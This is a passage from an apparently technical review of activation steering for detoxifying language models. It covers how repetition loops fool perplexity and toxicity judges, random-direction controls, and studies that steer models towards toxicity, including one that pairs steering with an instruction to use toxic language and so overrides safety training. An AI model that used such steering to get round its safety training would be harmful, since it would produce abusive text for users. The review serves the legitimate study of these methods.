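|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of means | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Selective steering, blurred pairing | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Perplexity missed the problem. On Gemma, the blurred version's median perplexity improved from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3, while the text got worse. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

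perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A loop can sharply lower a text's perplexity. Suppose a text has ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by 40 looping tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. Its perplexity is about 1.65, compared with 7 for a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/7.

Plain steering kept distinct-4 at about 0.9, so new repetition is unlikely to explain much of the large fall in toxicity that Makarov reports for it. Some of the fall might come from removing repetition that was already in the unsteered output. Makarov's models always output the most likely token, which often leads to loops even without steering. If an unsteered model repeats an insult and steering breaks the loop, the score can fall without much change in the attitude the text expresses. Makarov didn't push the models towards toxicity, so the sign test remains to be done on these vectors.

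Editing a model's weights can also cause collapse. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of chat models to stop them from answering harmful requests. Some edited models replied by repeating one word, and an automatic judge counted such replies as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. Stronger edits often lowered measured toxicity while making more of the replies repetitive. The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so using one instead of a classifier doesn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues added a separate detector for replies that are dominated by one token, repeat phrases or end in a loop.

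### Comparing edits at equal fluency

Steering harder usually lowers both toxicity and fluency, so we can learn little about a steering method from its results at a single strength. Yang and colleagues picked the strengths at which steering with their probes best preserved perplexity and word overlap. Higher strengths lowered toxicity further but worsened both quality measures. The chosen strengths (α) were 2 for Llama, 3 for Gemma, 5 for Mistral and 30 for GPT-2, so the same α can be mild in one model and destructive in another.

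A fair test can match edits on perplexity and compare their toxicity, as Lee and colleagues did in GPT-2, or match them on toxicity and compare their fluency, as Makarov did. Plain steering needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to reach the toxicity that selective steering reached at 3.

*GAPS* (2026) compares whole curves of perplexity against toxicity for Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. Methods that steer only some tokens, depending on the context, had lower perplexity at the same toxicity than methods that steer every token. This suggests that ordinary steering does part of its damage by pushing text that needed no correction. Makarov's results fit this, since every method at strength 3 raised perplexity by 23 to 37% on non-toxic prompts.

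Repetitive loops can lower perplexity, so two edits with equal perplexity may still differ in text quality. Matching the edits on distinct-4 as well would catch the clearest cases of repetition. Both measures should be computed on the steered continuations, not on Wikipedia text.

### Random directions as controls

The usual control for damage replaces αd with a vector of random numbers scaled to the same length. If each activation has n numbers, the cosine between a random vector and d typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. The random vector therefore moves the activation just as far but hardly moves it along d. If toxicity still falls, the drop didn't depend on the direction of the push.

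Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, though. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues compared their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with a random one, which did little harm at the same length but noticeably shifted the text at ten times that length. They also made a vector by subtracting the activations for blank space from those for a string of random letters, and it did disrupt the text when scaled to a comparable length. A control made of random numbers may therefore be too weak, because it doesn't push along directions that the model uses.

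*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a general study of difference-of-means steering, used stricter controls as well:

- Random vectors of the same length had an average effect of 0.001 on the target behaviour, against 0.124 for the real direction.
- Shuffling the labels before computing the direction kept the same texts and procedure but removed the contrast between them.
- The last control matched the disruption instead of the length. It changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did.

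All three controls had effects near zero. The control matched for disruption is the most relevant for toxicity because it directly tests whether an equally damaging edit would lower the score as much.

Comparing with one random direction isn't enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events. Its single random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The real direction still passed the sign test against it. At the lower strength, adding the real direction gave a result 23.7 points above the random direction's, and subtracting it gave one 17.8 points below. A weaker effect could easily have been smaller than the difference between random directions. Even with 20 random directions, a direction with no special effect has a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of beating them all.

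Few toxicity studies report such controls. Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces from several models. Each random subspace was perpendicular to the toxic subspace and had the same number of dimensions. Toxicity barely fell and in some cases rose. In the CausalDetox experiment, steering random attention heads had almost no effect.

These results make general damage a less likely explanation, but removing a random subspace is a fairly weak control. In GPT-2 Medium, with 1,024 numbers per activation, a value vector typically has only about 1/32 of its length along a random direction. If the value vectors extend further along the toxic directions, removing those directions changes the weights more than removing random ones. A fairer control would remove random directions until the weights had changed as much, or perplexity had risen as much, as when the toxic subspace was removed.

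### Steering summaries towards toxicity

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models towards toxicity while the models summarised news articles, chats and scientific papers. They computed the direction as a difference of means over 100 pairs of short passages, where one passage was toxic and the other gave the same information in neutral or constructive language. Summarising is closer to a fair test of whether steering can raise toxicity than continuing toxic prompts is, because almost none of the unsteered summaries were toxic.

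The table shows average scores for Llama-3.2-1B on news articles. The severe toxicity score is a separate output of toxic-bert.

| Steering strength | toxic-bert, toxicity | toxic-bert, severe toxicity | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The toxicity score passed the upward half of the sign test, but only at a strength that also degraded the text. The other two scores hardly moved. In the printed example, the strongest push turned a summary about household energy bills into a single repeated obscenity. A weaker push produced broken sentences with crude words about excrement and the remark that the article "is a joke". The remark is dismissive, but most of what the steering added was swearing.

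Braun and colleagues conclude that the vector captures the direction of toxicity and that safety training stops the models from writing coherent toxic summaries. The first conclusion seems too strong, because a vector that only promoted swear words would produce the same loop.

Subtracting the vector couldn't lower a score that was already near zero, but it changed the text. In the same example, a moderate push away from toxicity produced rambling praise full of words such as "positive", "warm" and "supportive". The strongest push produced the word "and" repeated many times. The direction therefore seems to affect mood as well as swearing, and large pushes in either direction broke the text.

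In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment hardly affected toxicity. This suggests that negative sentiment alone isn't enough to produce toxic text. The evidence is weak, though, because summarising a neutral news article and the model's training may both keep toxicity near zero whatever the sentiment.

### How safety training affects the upward test

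Safety training is a plausible reason why pushing the models toward toxicity didn't raise the score. At moderate strengths, the same method did change sentiment, topic and reading difficulty, which developers don't train models to avoid. However, re-amplifying toxic neurons in preference-tuned GPT-2 restored its toxicity without worsening perplexity, though the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text.

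Braun and colleagues also combined steering with an instruction to use toxic and harmful language. The instruction alone rarely worked. Steering and the instruction together strongly raised toxicity in Llama-3.2-3B at moderate steering strengths, without a complete breakdown of the text. The direction can evidently help produce readable toxic text when the model is instructed to write it. But it might do so by making the model more willing to follow the instruction, in which case the hostility would come from the instruction.

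The experiment has no models without safety training for comparison. The strengths also aren't comparable between properties, because each vector keeps its original length. If the toxicity vector is longer than the sentiment vector, a strength of 2 is a bigger push for toxicity and would damage the text sooner, with or without safety training. Applying pushes of equal length to the base and safety-trained versions of one model would help show whether safety training or vector length is responsible. If only the safety-trained version jumped from harmless text to loops of swearing, the training would be the likely cause.

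If pushing a safety-trained model toward toxicity doesn't raise its toxicity score, the result is hard to interpret. The direction may not represent toxicity, or safety training may block its effect until the push is large enough to make the text incoherent.

### Adding toxic wording to text that is already abusive

Upward steering works better when researchers calibrate its strength. *ConVAWG* steers selected messages in synthetic abusive dialogues at three levels of toxicity. The researchers chose the levels for each model by checking Detoxify scores, perplexity and diversity, so that the text stayed coherent.

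Switching the steering off lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.144 to 0.038, but language model judges rated the dialogues about the same. The study concludes that steering "mainly controls explicit toxic wording". The dialogues depict coercion and threats with or without steering, so most of the abuse comes from the scenario and the earlier stages of generation. Detoxify still gave the unsteered dialogues a very low average score.

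This is the clearest case of a toxicity direction raising the score in readable text, and the increase seems to come largely from vocabulary. The ratings don't show whether hostility also rose, because the judges rated whether toxic language was realistic in context, not how severe it was. To measure hostility directly, people could compare the steered and unsteered versions of the same message for contempt and threat.
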